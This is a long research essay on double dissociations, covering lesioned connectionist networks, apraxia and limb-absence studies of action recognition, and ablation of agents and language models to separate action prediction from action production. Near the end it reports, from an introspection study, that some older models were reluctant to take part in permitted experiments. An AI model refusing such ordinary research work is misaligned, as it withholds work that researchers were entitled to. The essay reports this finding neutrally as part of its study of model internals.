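Bullinaria and Chater concluded that a network that spreads its processing over many units can show only single dissociations. Bullinaria later found that such a network can show a double dissociation when the irregular items are also the more frequent ones in training. Networks learn both regular and frequent items faster and retain them longer under damage, so in this case regularity favors one set of items and frequency favors the other.

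He trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varied how much more often the irregular ones appeared. When they appeared about 30 times as often, light damage mostly destroyed regular items and heavy damage mostly destroyed irregular ones. This happened whether he removed hidden units or connections, but the two kinds of damage took effect at different rates, so he could obtain a crossover double dissociation by choosing suitable amounts of each. The argument that one shared resource cannot produce a crossover does not apply here, because two kinds of damage need not lie on a single scale of severity.

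The balance has to be delicate, and Bullinaria asks whether it is unnatural. However, he points out that frequency and regularity are confounded in real languages, since irregular words tend to disappear or become regular unless people use them often. He also attributes an earlier result to frequency. Virginia Marchman had trained a network on English past tenses and concluded that regular verbs were more vulnerable to damage than irregular ones, but she had shown the network irregular verbs up to 15 times as often.

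A comparison of action prediction and action production could have the same flaw. If a network was trained on many more requests for predictions than for moves, and the moves follow a simpler rule, differences in how ablation affects the two tasks may reflect its training history. A researcher who trains her own network could reduce this risk by matching the tasks for frequency and regularity. She may not know how often each task appeared in training if she is studying a language model trained on a large collection of text.

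Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, built a network that produces a double dissociation without any such confound. It draws spirals and loops by computing a series of numbers,

x(n+1) = λ x(n) [1 − x(n−1)],

and plotting each number against the one before. If λ, which sets the strength of feedback, is below 2, the points form a spiral. If it is above 2, they form a loop. Suppose the network uses λ = 1.95 for spirals and 2.05 for loops. Each quantity in the equation is an average over a group of units, so no single unit matters much and the same units take part in both drawings.

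Some connections in the network strengthen the feedback and others weaken it. A lesion that removes mostly strengthening connections might reduce λ by 5 percent. The setting for loops then falls from 2.05 to about 1.95, so the network draws a spiral when asked for a loop, but it can still draw spirals. A lesion that removes mostly weakening connections might raise λ by 5 percent. The setting for spirals then rises to about 2.05, so the network can no longer draw a spiral but can still draw a loop.

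In this network, P and Q are the same set, yet each lesion abolishes one task and spares the other. It implements the earlier hypothetical case in which too much push harms prediction and too little harms production. Ganis and Chater designed it around an equation with a sharp threshold, and they acknowledge that one such system does not show that a large class of realistic networks would behave the same way. The network does show that Bullinaria and Chater's conclusion cannot hold for every distributed network. Ganis and Chater also suggest having a system perform both tasks at once, which a network like theirs generally cannot do because λ has only one value at a time.

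### Searching for extreme cases

All these results come from lesions that the researchers described by site, type or amount. Neuropsychologists usually see patients one at a time, and they write about the unusual ones. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, asked how much of a double dissociation this selection could explain.

Researchers trained a network with 200 hidden units to form English plurals and past tenses. It learned 2,280 nouns, of which 26 were irregular, and 946 verbs, of which 122 were irregular. They then damaged copies of one trained network 1,065 times, each time removing a random 3 percent of the connections. They expressed each score as a percentage of the undamaged network's score.

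Although every lesion was equally severe, the results varied widely. Scores on regular verbs formed a skewed bell curve, with most copies moderately impaired and a few either barely or severely impaired. Scores on irregular nouns had a similar spread. The two scores were only partly correlated, so some copies did well on irregular nouns and badly on regular verbs, and others did the reverse. A researcher who saw only one copy of each kind would find a double dissociation, even though the network has a single route for all words. Juola and Plunkett found such pairs in nearly every comparison they made, though few copies were much better at irregular verbs than at regular ones.

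Some of this variation comes from small numbers of words. The undamaged network inflected only 20 irregular nouns correctly, so losing one lowers the score by 5 percentage points. Small numbers cannot explain all of the variation, because scores on the hundreds of regular verbs also varied.

The averages can still be informative. *Stochastic double dissociations in distributed models of semantic memory* (1999) describes a similar experiment with knowledge of living and non-living things, in which each of two networks received 1,000 random lesions. On average, a double dissociation appeared only when the network was modular and the two kinds of knowledge relied differently on the modalities. But by picking rare lesions out of each thousand, the researchers could find double dissociations in both networks. Plaut and Shallice's result does not depend on such selection, since it holds for averages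 over fifty lesions at each site.

A researcher who ablates every head in a language model faces the same selection problem. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, each equally important to prediction and production. She ablates each in turn and subtracts the loss in production from the loss in prediction. Since the heads matter equally to both, every difference is noise. She sets a cut-off in each tail that noise passes 1 percent of the time. About ten heads will appear to matter more for prediction and about ten more for production. Any head from the first group forms an apparent double dissociation with any head from the second, which makes about 10 × 10 = 100 of them.

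These differences may look substantial. Suppose she tests each ablation on its own sample of 400 prompts per task, and the true accuracy is always 90 percent. The standard error of one accuracy score is then √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 2.1 points. The 1 percent cut-off is 2.33 standard errors from zero, or about 5 points. The most extreme of the 1,000 heads would probably show a difference of about 7 points, and she could easily think of an explanation for it.

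Retesting the twenty selected heads on new prompts would expose the error. Each head has a 1 percent chance of passing the same cut-off again, so the expected number of pairs in which both heads pass is 100 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01.

A second test does not remove the variation that Juola and Plunkett found. Their lesions had real effects, so removing the same connections again would have produced the same errors on the same words. Likewise, a head may affect prediction more than production every time a researcher ablates it, simply because ablating any component of a complicated network will disrupt some answers more than others. The researcher therefore also needs to know how often random ablations of the same size produce a difference as large. Li and Subramani's comparison with random sets of components serves a similar purpose. Juola and Plunkett note that this is easier with networks than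 with patients, because researchers can damage the same network repeatedly until they know what is typical.

### Modules that double dissociations miss

Separate modules can exist without a double dissociation. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, systematically damaged a simple electrical system and argued that double dissociations in a modular system typically will not reveal its modules.

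If the network that predicts the other player's pick and takes the opposite uses a separate module for each step, ablating the first module ruins both prediction and production, while ablating the second ruins only production. No ablation of a whole module ruins prediction alone, because the prediction module comes first and production depends on its output. The network therefore shows no double dissociation, even though its two modules have clearly different functions.

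Random damage may fail to reveal separate modules even when each task has one. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network that does arithmetic, with 100 units for long multiplication, 100 for long division and 200 others. Suppose the other 200 serve both tasks. A lesion that destroys one random unit has a one in four chance of hitting the division module, but the chance that a lesion of ten random units falls entirely within that module is below one in a million. Larger random lesions will almost always damage something that both tasks need, so a researcher could make an enormous number of them without finding a selective one.

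Bullinaria and Chater point out that brain injuries may isolate one module better than this if neurons with related functions lie close together, because a local injury can then destroy much of that module and little else. The order of neurons in a transformer's MLP block is arbitrary, so a researcher who ablates a hundred consecutive neurons has no reason to expect them to work together.

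## Brain lesions that separate recognising actions from performing them

Neuropsychologists have applied this reasoning to recognising another person's action and performing it oneself, two human abilities that resemble action prediction and action production. Whether these abilities can be separated became an active question after researchers found mirror neurons in the premotor cortex of monkeys, a region that helps prepare movements. These neurons fire both when a monkey grasps a piece of food and when it watches somebody else do so.

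Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues proposed that people understand actions by a similar mechanism, which psychologists call *motor simulation*. On their account, an observer's brain translates the movements she sees into the motor commands she would use to make them, and she recognises the action because she knows what action those commands produce. Motor regions of the human brain do become active when people watch actions, but Urgesi, Candidi and Avenanti (2014) point out in *Neuroanatomical substrates of action perception and understanding* that this correlation cannot establish that the activity is necessary for recognition. Lesions offer a more direct test of whether it is necessary.

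The motor simulation hypothesis holds that recognising an action requires the observer's own motor representation of it. A single patient who has lost that representation and still recognises the action normally would refute the hypothesis. A patient who can perform actions but not recognise them would not refute it, because recognition may also need other abilities, such as vision. Critics therefore need only half of a double dissociation, provided that their patient has lost the representation itself and not just the ability to move, since someone with a paralysed arm may still have motor representations of the actions it can no longer perform.

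### Patients with apraxia

Much of the evidence comes from people with apraxia, whose trouble with skilled actions is not due to weakness or loss of sensation. In 2005 Laurel Buxbaum and two colleagues tested how well 44 left-hemisphere stroke patients could mime tool use and recognise such mimes. Scores on the two tasks were closely related, and one part of the parietal lobe seemed critical to both, so the researchers concluded that the same mechanisms serve both abilities.

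In 2007, Negri and colleagues tested 37 similar patients and also found a correlation, this time between using tools and recognising mimed actions. They then looked at individual patients. Six were impaired at using tools but recognised mimes normally, while several others used tools normally but were poor at recognising mimes. They therefore rejected the strongest version of the hypothesis, which says that a person must be able to perform actions to recognise them.

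The correlation is compatible with the exceptions, although a claim of necessity would not be. A large stroke is likely to damage several neighbouring systems at once, so scores on two tasks may be correlated even if the tasks depend on different systems.

Tarhan, Watson and Buxbaum (2015), in *Shared and Distinct Neuroanatomic Regions Critical for Tool-related Action Production and Recognition*, question both halves of this double dissociation. The six patients who could recognise mimes may have had damage close to the motor output, beyond where the brain stores knowledge of actions. That knowledge could then be intact and necessary for both tasks. The patients with the opposite pattern may have had an advantage because they were holding real tools. Seeing and handling a tool can help a patient with apraxia use it almost normally even if her knowledge of the action is damaged. For this reason,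 Tarhan and colleagues asked their own patients to mime.

*Limb apraxia and active inference in the visuomotor pathways* describes a computer model of how people see and perform gestures. Impairing different links in the model reproduced different aspects of apraxia, including a failure to recognise familiar gestures.

Conclusions from single cases also depend on how demanding the tests are. *Preserved Tool Knowledge in the Context of Impaired Action Knowledge* describes case AA, who misplaced his hands and fingers when he used objects, mimed their use or imitated gestures. Yet he scored at ceiling or within the normal range when he matched mimes to tools and judged whether gestures were familiar. One objection is that the wrong answers in the recognition tests differed from the right ones in content, while AA's own errors were in form. A patient with only a rough memory of hammering could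 tell it from sawing and still hammer badly. This is Teuber's worry that one task may be easier than the other.

The case of J.R. is harder to explain in this way. Researchers followed J.R. for three years while regions that supposedly carry out simulation, including the premotor cortex, wasted away on both sides of the brain (recounted in Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023, *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*). J.R. had increasing difficulty performing actions but recognised them as accurately and quickly as healthy people did.

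### Where the damage lies

Defenders of a motor contribution rely more on groups of patients than on single cases. In *lesion-symptom mapping*, researchers divide the brain into small volumes and test whether patients with damage to each one do worse than patients without it. Urgesi and colleagues combined 11 such studies, with 361 patients. Difficulty perceiving and understanding actions was consistently associated with damage to three regions of the left hemisphere, in the inferior frontal, inferior parietal and temporal cortex. The association was most consistent across studies for the frontal region, which is thought to correspond to the part of the monkey brain where mirror neurons were first found. Urgesi and colleagues conclude that premotor and parietal regions play a crucial role in recognising actions.

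The meta-analysis shows that these regions matter, but a region can contain more than one system, and the analysis did not compare recognition with production. It also left out single-patient reports, because mapping requires a comparison between groups. It therefore could not show whether some patients with frontal damage and severe production deficits recognise actions perfectly well.

Two of the studies illustrate how much the results depend on the task. Pazzaglia and colleagues (2008) mapped the lesions of 33 patients, 21 of them with apraxia, who watched videos of actions and judged whether each was correct. Poor scores were associated with damage to the inferior frontal cortex. Another group gave the same videos to 13 patients with aphasia, a language disorder, but showed them three versions of each action and asked which was correct. Poor scores were then associated with temporal damage,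 with no detectable link to inferior frontal damage. Urgesi and colleagues suggest that patients who can compare a correct version with incorrect ones do not need to simulate the action. However, with only 13 patients, the second study could easily have missed a frontal effect.

Pazzaglia and colleagues also found that patients who had trouble imitating mouth actions tended to have trouble recognising them, and the same was true of arm and hand actions. The overall severity of brain damage would not explain why the two deficits involve the same part of the body, so this pattern is better evidence for a motor contribution to recognition than a correlation between total scores.

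Language problems also make lesion results harder to interpret. *A Role for the Action Observation Network in Apraxia After Stroke* mapped the lesions linked to poor gesture production, imitation and recognition in a large group of stroke patients. All the cortical regions it identified were in the left hemisphere, but none remained significant after the researchers controlled for picture-naming ability. Language problems may have lowered patients' scores on the gesture tasks. Alternatively, the same strokes may damage both language and action systems, in which case controlling for naming removes real effects on action.

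Tarhan and colleagues tested how well the same 131 patients with left-hemisphere strokes could perform and recognise actions. They looked for areas where damage made one ability worse than the patient's score on the other would predict, after accounting for total lesion size. Damage to the primary motor and somatosensory cortices and the inferior parietal lobule disproportionately impaired performance, while damage where the temporal and occipital lobes meet disproportionately impaired recognition, although this second pattern was relatively rare. Damage to the posterior middle temporal gyrus impaired both abilities.

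Most of these regions lie outside the supposed human mirror system. A disproportionate deficit is not necessarily a selective one, but the pattern fits partial overlap between recognising and performing actions better than complete separation or total overlap. Rumiati et al. (2010) had also argued, from earlier evidence, that neither of those extremes accounts for the observations.

### People born without arms

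An adult with apraxia had normal motor representations before her stroke, and some of them may survive it. People born without upper limbs, by contrast, have never performed an arm movement that they could simulate. Available evidence suggests that their motor cortex doesn't represent the missing limbs, and that neighbouring parts of the body take over the space. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that if such people recognise arm actions as well as anyone else, one can conclude that simulation is not necessary for the task.

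In 2016 Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested five people born without normal upper limbs. In the first experiment, an actress mimed actions such as playing the guitar, and the participants saw longer and longer clips of each mime until they could name it. All five did as well as the controls. In the second experiment, the participants saw only 12 dots of light marking an actor's joints. Three of the five were worse at recognising arm actions than leg actions, relative to the controls, but the other two were not. Vannuscorps and Caramazza took these two as proof that people can recognise actions by vision alone even when the image is extremely poor.

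The researchers changed their minds after testing three more people. The group of eight still needed no more information than the 27 controls to recognise ordinary mimes. With the dots, however, the seven who had legs recognised a median of 10 of the 20 arm actions, compared with 14 for the controls. For the 20 other actions, the medians were 18 and 17. Both groups recognised nearly all of the same arm actions when an actor mimed them in ordinary video, so unfamiliarity with the actions does not explain the difficulty with the dots.

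Vannuscorps and Caramazza now think that people normally recognise a familiar action by matching what they see to a stored visual description, and that simulation helps when this matching fails. An observer who covertly imitates a movement can keep it in mind after the visual trace has faded, and may also recognise it as part of an action she knows how to perform. They compare this with people who can no longer recognise letters by sight but can identify them by tracing their shapes.

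A defender of simulation could reply that people born without arms have had a lifetime to develop unusually efficient vision, and Vannuscorps and Caramazza accept that this is possible. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* makes a similar concession about people born with facial paralysis. Their normal recognition of expressions is an "existence proof" that vision can work without simulation, but it does not imply that other people recognise expressions this way.

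Vannuscorps and Caramazza still doubt the compensation explanation, because some people who lose motor abilities as adults also recognise actions normally, and people born without arms use the same brain network for the task as everyone else. When people born without arms watch hand actions, the regions that control their mouths and legs do become active. Vannuscorps and Caramazza think this activity follows recognition and so cannot contribute to it, though a defender of motor simulation might argue that these people simulate the action with another part of the body.

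### Predicting how an action will continue

An observer may recognise that someone is putting a cup on a saucer without knowing exactly where the hand will be half a second later. Evidence about recognition therefore doesn't settle whether the motor system is involved in predicting actions, and several findings suggest that it is. Elite basketball players predict the outcome of free throws earlier and more accurately than coaches and sports journalists, who have comparable visual experience. Mirror neurons in monkeys keep firing when a screen hides the end of a grasp. *The timing and precision of action prediction in the aging brain* reports that premotor and parietal regions become active when people predict actions that are briefly out of sight.

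These findings are also correlational. To test whether the premotor cortex is needed, Stadler and colleagues (2012) disrupted it briefly with magnetic pulses through the skull. Their participants watched actions that disappeared for a moment and then resumed, sometimes at the wrong point. Pulses over the left dorsal premotor cortex made participants worse at detecting the errors, but only when the pulses came at the start of the gap. Pulses over a control site had no such effect.

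Brich, Bächle and colleagues (2018), in *Real-Time Prediction of Observed Action Requires Integrity of the Dorsal Premotor Cortex*, considered those results statistically weak and ran a similar experiment. Twenty-two people, split into two equal groups, watched videos of a hand performing everyday actions. Each video disappeared for 600 milliseconds, and participants then judged whether it had resumed at the right moment, too early or too late. In the first run, both groups received a single pulse over the primary motor cortex as a baseline, and each was correct on 66.7 percent of trials. In the second run, one group received four pulses over the left dorsal premotor cortex, and its accuracy fell to 57.3 percent. The other received sham stimulation and scored 71.0 percent.

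The sham group makes it unlikely that fatigue or discomfort caused the decline. Brich and colleagues acknowledge that the dorsal premotor cortex also takes part in judging time when there is no action to predict, so the pulses may have impaired a general sense of timing rather than action prediction specifically. Vannuscorps and Caramazza object more broadly to such studies because stimulating a motor area can also affect the visual areas connected to it. Brich and colleagues also did not test whether the same pulses impaired the participants' own actions. Their experiment is evidence that a premotor region contributes to prediction, but it cannot show whether prediction and production share mechanisms within that region.

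Vannuscorps and Caramazza, however, report that people with congenital or acquired motor disorders can infer the likely outcome of an action from fine details of the movement as efficiently as other people. These results do not contradict those of Brich and colleagues, because predicting an action's outcome differs from predicting a hand's position to within a fraction of a second.

### Necessary and normal contributions

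Critics such as Gregory Hickok, Bradford Mahon and Caramazza take cases of spared recognition as evidence against motor theories. Defenders point to the correlations and lesion maps. Separating two claims resolves part of the disagreement. One is that a motor contribution is *necessary*, meaning that people cannot recognise actions without it. The other is that it is *normal*, meaning that people with intact brains ordinarily use it, whether or not something else could replace it.

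Patients who can still recognise actions are much stronger evidence against the first claim than against the second. Rizzolatti and his colleagues accept that people can recognise actions by vision alone. They claim only that simulation provides an immediate understanding that needs no further inference. J.R.'s normal speed is evidence against even this weaker claim, as is the speed of people born without arms in earlier studies. But Vannuscorps and Caramazza note that the main statistical test in two such studies had only about a 60 percent chance of detecting a deficit of two standard deviations in one person, so a smaller loss of speed could easily have gone unnoticed.

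There is also some evidence that the visual and motor systems can compensate for each other. Urgesi and colleagues describe an experiment in which disrupting a visual region in the temporal lobe strengthened the motor system's response while healthy people looked at body postures. If compensation also works in the other direction, a patient who can no longer simulate actions could recognise them normally by vision, even if she relied on simulation before her injury. Vannuscorps and Caramazza reply that nobody has produced good evidence that people normally need simulation to recognise familiar actions, and that we should prefer the simpler theory until somebody does. That is a reasonable way to choose between theories, but it does not make the lesions evidence that simulation normally contributes nothing.

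The lesion evidence refutes the claim that people must be able to perform an action to recognise it. Together with the evidence from people born without arms, it also makes it very unlikely that people need to simulate a familiar, clearly visible action to recognise it. This evidence leaves open whether simulation normally contributes something that vision can replace. For actions that are hard to see, the experiments with dots suggest that simulation does contribute, since people born without arms still had difficulty despite having a lifetime to compensate. Similarly, a neural network that still predicts normally after an ablation may use the ablated component when intact, even though it can predict without it.

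## Where action prediction and action production can part inside a network

A network may use nearly all the same components to predict another player's move and to choose its own, and separate the two tasks only shortly before the answer. Ablations at that late point, like brain damage close to the motor output, can produce a double dissociation that reveals little about the earlier stages.

### Four stages in the constructed game

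Suppose the network in the constructed game answers every request in four stages. First, an attention head W reads the closing request and marks which player's pick it concerns. Second, eight heads and MLP blocks find the other player's last pick, detect that the picks alternate, and arrive at the expected next pick, blue. Third, component C passes on the expected pick for a prediction request, and component O passes on its opposite for a production request. Finally, a block F raises the logit of the word for that pick.

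P then consists of W, the eight evaluating components, C and F. Q has O in place of C but is otherwise the same, so the two sets share ten of their 11 members.

A researcher can ablate an *edge*, the connection from one component to a later one, by replacing only what the later component receives from the earlier one. All other components still receive the earlier component's normal output. In the table below, one ablation cuts the edges from the evaluation stage to C, and another cuts those to O. The numbers are invented. Scores run from 0 (guessing) to 100 (every answer correct), so 90 means that 95 percent of answers are correct, and 25 means 62.5 percent.

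| Ablation | Action prediction | Action production |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 |
| Edges from the evaluation stage to C | 25 | 89 |
| Edges from the evaluation stage to O | 89 | 25 |
| The whole evaluation stage | 1 | 2 |

Cutting the edges produces a clean crossover. If the one-point losses are real, it is also a reversed association. A researcher who tested only the edges might report that prediction and production use separate components, although 10 of the 12 serve both. Her result would be correct about C and O, but she would learn nothing from it about how the network predicts the other player's action.

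Ablating the evaluation stage reduces both tasks to guessing, as one would expect if they share it. However, a network in which four of the eight evaluating components work only for prediction and the other four only for production could produce the same table. Removing all eight would still ruin both tasks, and cutting the edges would have the same effects as before. The researcher can distinguish the two networks only by ablating the components in smaller groups. Removing the four prediction components from the divided network ruins prediction and leaves production at 90, whereas removing any four from the shared network harms both tasks, if every component is needed. Ablating F would also ruin both tasks in either network, but the researcher is not looking for a shared way of writing "blue".

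Ablating W can mislead her in another way. Suppose that, without a signal from W, the network treats every request as a request for its own move. Production stays at 90, but prediction falls to −90, with only 5 percent of predictions correct, because the winning pick is always the opposite of the correct prediction. W then looks necessary only for prediction, even though the intact network uses it in both tasks. A network that has lost its evaluation stage performs at chance, whereas one that has lost W gives good answers to the wrong request. Accuracy well below chance therefore suggests that the ablation has made the network confuse the two tasks, not that it has removed the ability to do one of them.

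### Differences between the tasks themselves

Two tasks can dissociate for reasons unrelated to prediction and production. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) ablated agents that only choose their own actions. One agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, another had to swing the pole up first, and a third had to swing up a pendulum without a cart. Silencing 30 percent of the units in the first hidden layer did not affect balancing but usually impaired both swing-up tasks. In the second layer, ablations of the same size nearly always severely impaired the two cart tasks but often left the pendulum task unharmed.

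Balancing and the pendulum task therefore show a double dissociation between layers, even though both tasks involve action production. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing up a pole and the second how to control a cart. They may be right, but each task had its own agent, so the comparison is between two networks with different weights. Either way, a dissociation between one prediction task and one production task could equally well come from a difference between the tasks other than prediction versus production.

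In the constructed game, the two prompts must differ somewhere to indicate which task the network should perform. If one ends with "Their pick:" and the other with "Your pick:", a head that responds to the word "your" may matter to production for that reason alone. Testing several wordings would show whether the dissociation depends on them. The dissociation could also come from the answer format. If the network predicts in a full sentence but moves with a single word, ablating a component that helps to build sentences will damage only prediction. A longer request also moves the answer to a later position, which matters for any head that attends a fixed number of tokens back.

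An ablation can appear to separate prediction from production because of which answers happen to be correct. If it only pushes every answer towards red, it harms prediction and helps production on positions where the other player has just picked red. The researcher can cancel this bias by including equally many positions where it has the opposite effect.

Matching the tasks for accuracy doesn't make them equally difficult. Suppose the network is 90% accurate on both, but the correct word's logit typically exceeds the wrong word's by 1.5 in prediction and by 4 in production. An ablation that reduces both margins by 2 will reverse most predictions but few produced actions. The accuracy scores will then show a dissociation even though both tasks lost the same amount in logits.

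The result may also depend on how closely the other player's rule for choosing actions resembles the network's own. If the other player is a copy of the network, the network could predict its action by running its own decision procedure with the players swapped. If the other player alternates between actions, the network could continue the pattern without using that procedure. The same network might therefore use many of the same components for prediction and production with one opponent and very few with another, and a study that used only alternating players would not show this difference.

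### Networks with known wiring

Some engineers have designed agents to predict others by means of their own policy. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use one network f for both players:

own action = f(s_self, z_self, z_other; θ)

other's action = f(s_other, z_other, z_self; θ)

Here s is the game state from one player's position, z is a player's goal, and θ is the set of weights, which both lines share. The agent does not know the other player's goal, so it estimates z_other. After each move by the other player, it adjusts the estimate to make that move more probable under the second line, then uses the estimate in the first line to choose its own move.

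The method assumes that the other player would act as the agent would in the same position. In one game, a player has to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the partner walks through. An agent can use its own policy to model its partner only if it has learned both roles, and the agents did learn both.

In this design, prediction and production share every weight, but an ablation could still dissociate them. The agent runs the network separately for each player, so if a researcher ablates a unit only in the run that chooses the agent's own move, its prediction of the other player's response to a given position does not change. She could produce the same misleading dissociation in a transformer by ablating a head at only some token positions. Even if she ablates the unit in both runs, it may affect one more than the other, because standing on a switch and walking to a goal require different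 computations.

A second design gives one network two output layers. In *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2019) built agents in which one output layer gives the agent's own action and another predicts the other player's. The two tasks share all the hidden layers. Neither output layer feeds the other, so ablating either would abolish the ability it serves and leave the other ability unchanged. The wiring alone would therefore produce the crossover in the constructed table.

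Training on both tasks helped these agents earn more reward than a standard agent when carrying objects with a partner and in a small version of Pommerman, a game in which players try to trap each other with bombs. The shared layers may have learned features useful for both tasks. But the standard agent had no second task, so the comparison does not show that learning to predict the other player helped more than another extra task would have.

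Even when prediction and production share layers, production may not use what prediction has learned. Raileanu and colleagues tested such an agent in a game where players should collect coins of their own colour and their partner's colour and avoid a third. The agent correctly predicted which of five actions its partner would take next about 50 percent of the time. Yet it picked up as many coins of the third colour as of its partner's colour, which suggests that it did not use its partner's goal when choosing its own moves.

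Hernandez-Leal and colleagues also tried an arrangement with less sharing. After some common layers, the network divides into one section that learns the other player's policy and another that chooses the agent's own action. Features from the first section feed into the second. In another agent that Raileanu and colleagues tested, the predictor is a separate network whose hidden state feeds into the policy network. The predictor in either arrangement therefore belongs to both P and Q, even though it was built as a separate component, and ablating it could harm production too. A researcher who ablated the specialised parts of each design might find a cleaner double dissociation in the agent with common layers than in the agent with a separate predictor.

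The clearest case of prediction without production is a network that never acts. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained an observer called ToMnet to predict the actions of agents moving around small grid worlds. One part of ToMnet summarises an agent's behaviour in past episodes, another does the same for the current episode so far, and a third combines these summaries with the current state to predict the next action. ToMnet shares no components with the agents it observes, so ablating it cannot affect what they do. Like the people born without arms, it cannot show whether a system that both predicts and produces actions would use separate components for the two tasks.

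### Language models

During *pretraining*, a language model learns to assign probabilities to the next token in a very large collection of text. If the text includes transcripts of the constructed game, the model learns to predict every player's lines in the same way, regardless of which player it may later represent. When someone uses the model to play, a program outside the network takes the model's probabilities for the next token on that player's line, draws a token at random from them and adds it to the transcript. The model therefore produces an action through the same kind of prediction, followed by a random draw that the network does not perform.

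For a model that has had only pretraining, comparing P with Q amounts to comparing two speakers. The players follow different strategies, so some components may matter more on one player's lines than on the other's. But the same could be true of two players when the model represents neither of them. A double dissociation would then show a difference between two characters rather than between prediction and production. Tasks learned in the same way can also depend on different components. Li and Subramani's six tasks shared almost no important neurons, although a language model performs all of them by predicting the next token.

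A researcher can measure what a language model predicts about another player by asking it what the player will pick or by reading its probabilities for the next word on that player's line. The model produces its answer to a question on its own turn, so the answer also depends on the components it uses to answer questions. If an ablation makes the answer wrong but leaves the probabilities unchanged, it has damaged the reporting of the prediction but not the prediction itself. A researcher who only asks questions could not distinguish this from damage to the prediction.

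*Post-training*, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, could separate the two tasks. Developers often train only on the assistant's replies at this stage, so the model gets no more practice at predicting the other speaker and may get worse at it as the weights change. Training by reward could have a larger effect, because it favours replies that achieve a result over replies that a typical writer would give. A pretrained model might continue a poor player's transcript with poor picks, while a model rewarded for scoring points would make picks likely to score. Its predictions about the opponent could still come from the same components as before. In terms of the four stages, reward might have changed only component O, or it might have built a new route from the position to the move. Running the same ablations on a model before and after post-training would help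 distinguish these possibilities.

There is some evidence that post-trained models treat their own words differently from words someone else put into their replies. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted an unrelated word, "bread", as a reply by Claude Opus 4.1. On its next turn, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added a vector representing "bread" to the model's activations before the inserted reply, the model called the word intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as the text.

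This need not involve a mechanism specific to the model's own actions. A language model computes the probability of each word regardless of who wrote it, so a mechanism that detects unexpected words might give the same result and could work equally well on another speaker's lines. Lindsey does not claim to have identified the mechanism and notes that it may be shallow and narrowly specialised. Post-training also affected the results, which complicates comparisons between versions of a model. Some older models were reluctant to take part, and variants trained to avoid refusals did better. If a model becomes worse at answering questions about another agent after post-training, it may have become less willing to answer rather than less able to predict.

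### Evidence from trained networks

Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, searched small networks for units that resemble mirror neurons. The networks learned to choose actions for Frog, who moves through a simple game with a partner, Toad. Either character can run out of energy, which Wyrick calls distress. In one network that chose the right action in 92 percent of test positions, four first-layer units were more active when either character was in distress than when neither was. One unit's mean activation was 0.003 without distress and about 0.04 or more with it. Wyrick traced the weights forward from these units and found connections to the actions of leaping ahead and helping Toad.

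Wyrick's mirror-like units are weak evidence that prediction and production share machinery. The network chooses only Frog's actions and never predicts Toad's, so the units respond to the two characters' situations within a single production task. The input also marks distress with the number 9 for both characters, so a unit that only detects a 9 would look like a mirror neuron. Wyrick inferred the units' roles from the weights, not from ablations, so it is uncertain how much the network's choices depend on them. In a training run that Wyrick plotted, the mirror-like pattern was strongest early and declined as the network improved, so the improvement evidently did not require more of it.

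Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether learning about itself helps a network learn about others. They trained networks to classify images, and trained some of them to also predict their own attention, meaning which parts of the image would influence their processing most. They then froze all but the last part of each network and trained that part to distinguish another network's real attention patterns from scrambled ones, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

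| Network that judges | Observed network predicts its own attention | Observed network does not |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts its own attention | 80.87 percent correct | 54.58 percent correct |
| Does not | 70.61 percent correct | 52.78 percent correct |

Since most of the network was frozen, the improvement from 70.61 to 80.87 percent suggests that layers trained to model the network's own attention were also useful for judging another network's attention. The same kind of network was no better at learning to classify new images, so this was not a general advantage in learning a second task. The larger effect was that networks that predict their own attention became easier for other networks to judge. When the observed network lacked this ability, it made very little difference whether the judging network had it. The layers may therefore have helped mainly in judging networks that resembled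 their own.

In a further experiment, pairs of networks coloured an image together and lost reward when both chose the same pixels. Pairs in which both networks predicted their own attention earned the most. When only one network predicted its own attention, its partner learned to colour more and more pixels, which fits the idea that the first network had become easier to predict. Even this experiment does not directly measure how well one network predicts another's actions, so it cannot show that the same components predict and choose actions.

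Similar representations also don't imply shared components. In *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used two separately trained models, one that recognises actions in videos and one that controls a robot arm. After fitting a linear map from each model's representations to a common space, they could match observed actions to the corresponding executed ones with more than 60 percent accuracy. The models have no components in common, so ablating one would leave the other unchanged.

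Predictions about a network's own future are different because they can directly influence what it does. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Simple probes could read from the agent's activations which squares it would later step onto and where it would push the boxes. Altering these representations could steer the agent into carrying out a different plan, so the same representations both predicted and guided its actions. But Sokoban has only one player, so the study did not test predictions about other agents.

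Lindsey notes that earlier studies found language models have some ability to predict their own responses, though most of these studies did not examine the models' activations. A model might predict its response by using the components that would produce it, or by relying on facts about its usual behaviour learned in training, just as it could learn facts about a different model. Accuracy alone does not decide between these explanations. Lindsey counts a self-description as introspective only if, among other things, it depends causally on the internal state it describes and the model could not have inferred it from its own earlier outputs. An ablation could help distinguish the two explanations. If it changes the model's response and the model's prediction changes to match, the prediction probably draws on the components that produce the response. If the prediction still describes the old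 response, the model is more likely to be relying on learned facts. Neither result would show whether the model predicts other agents in the same way.

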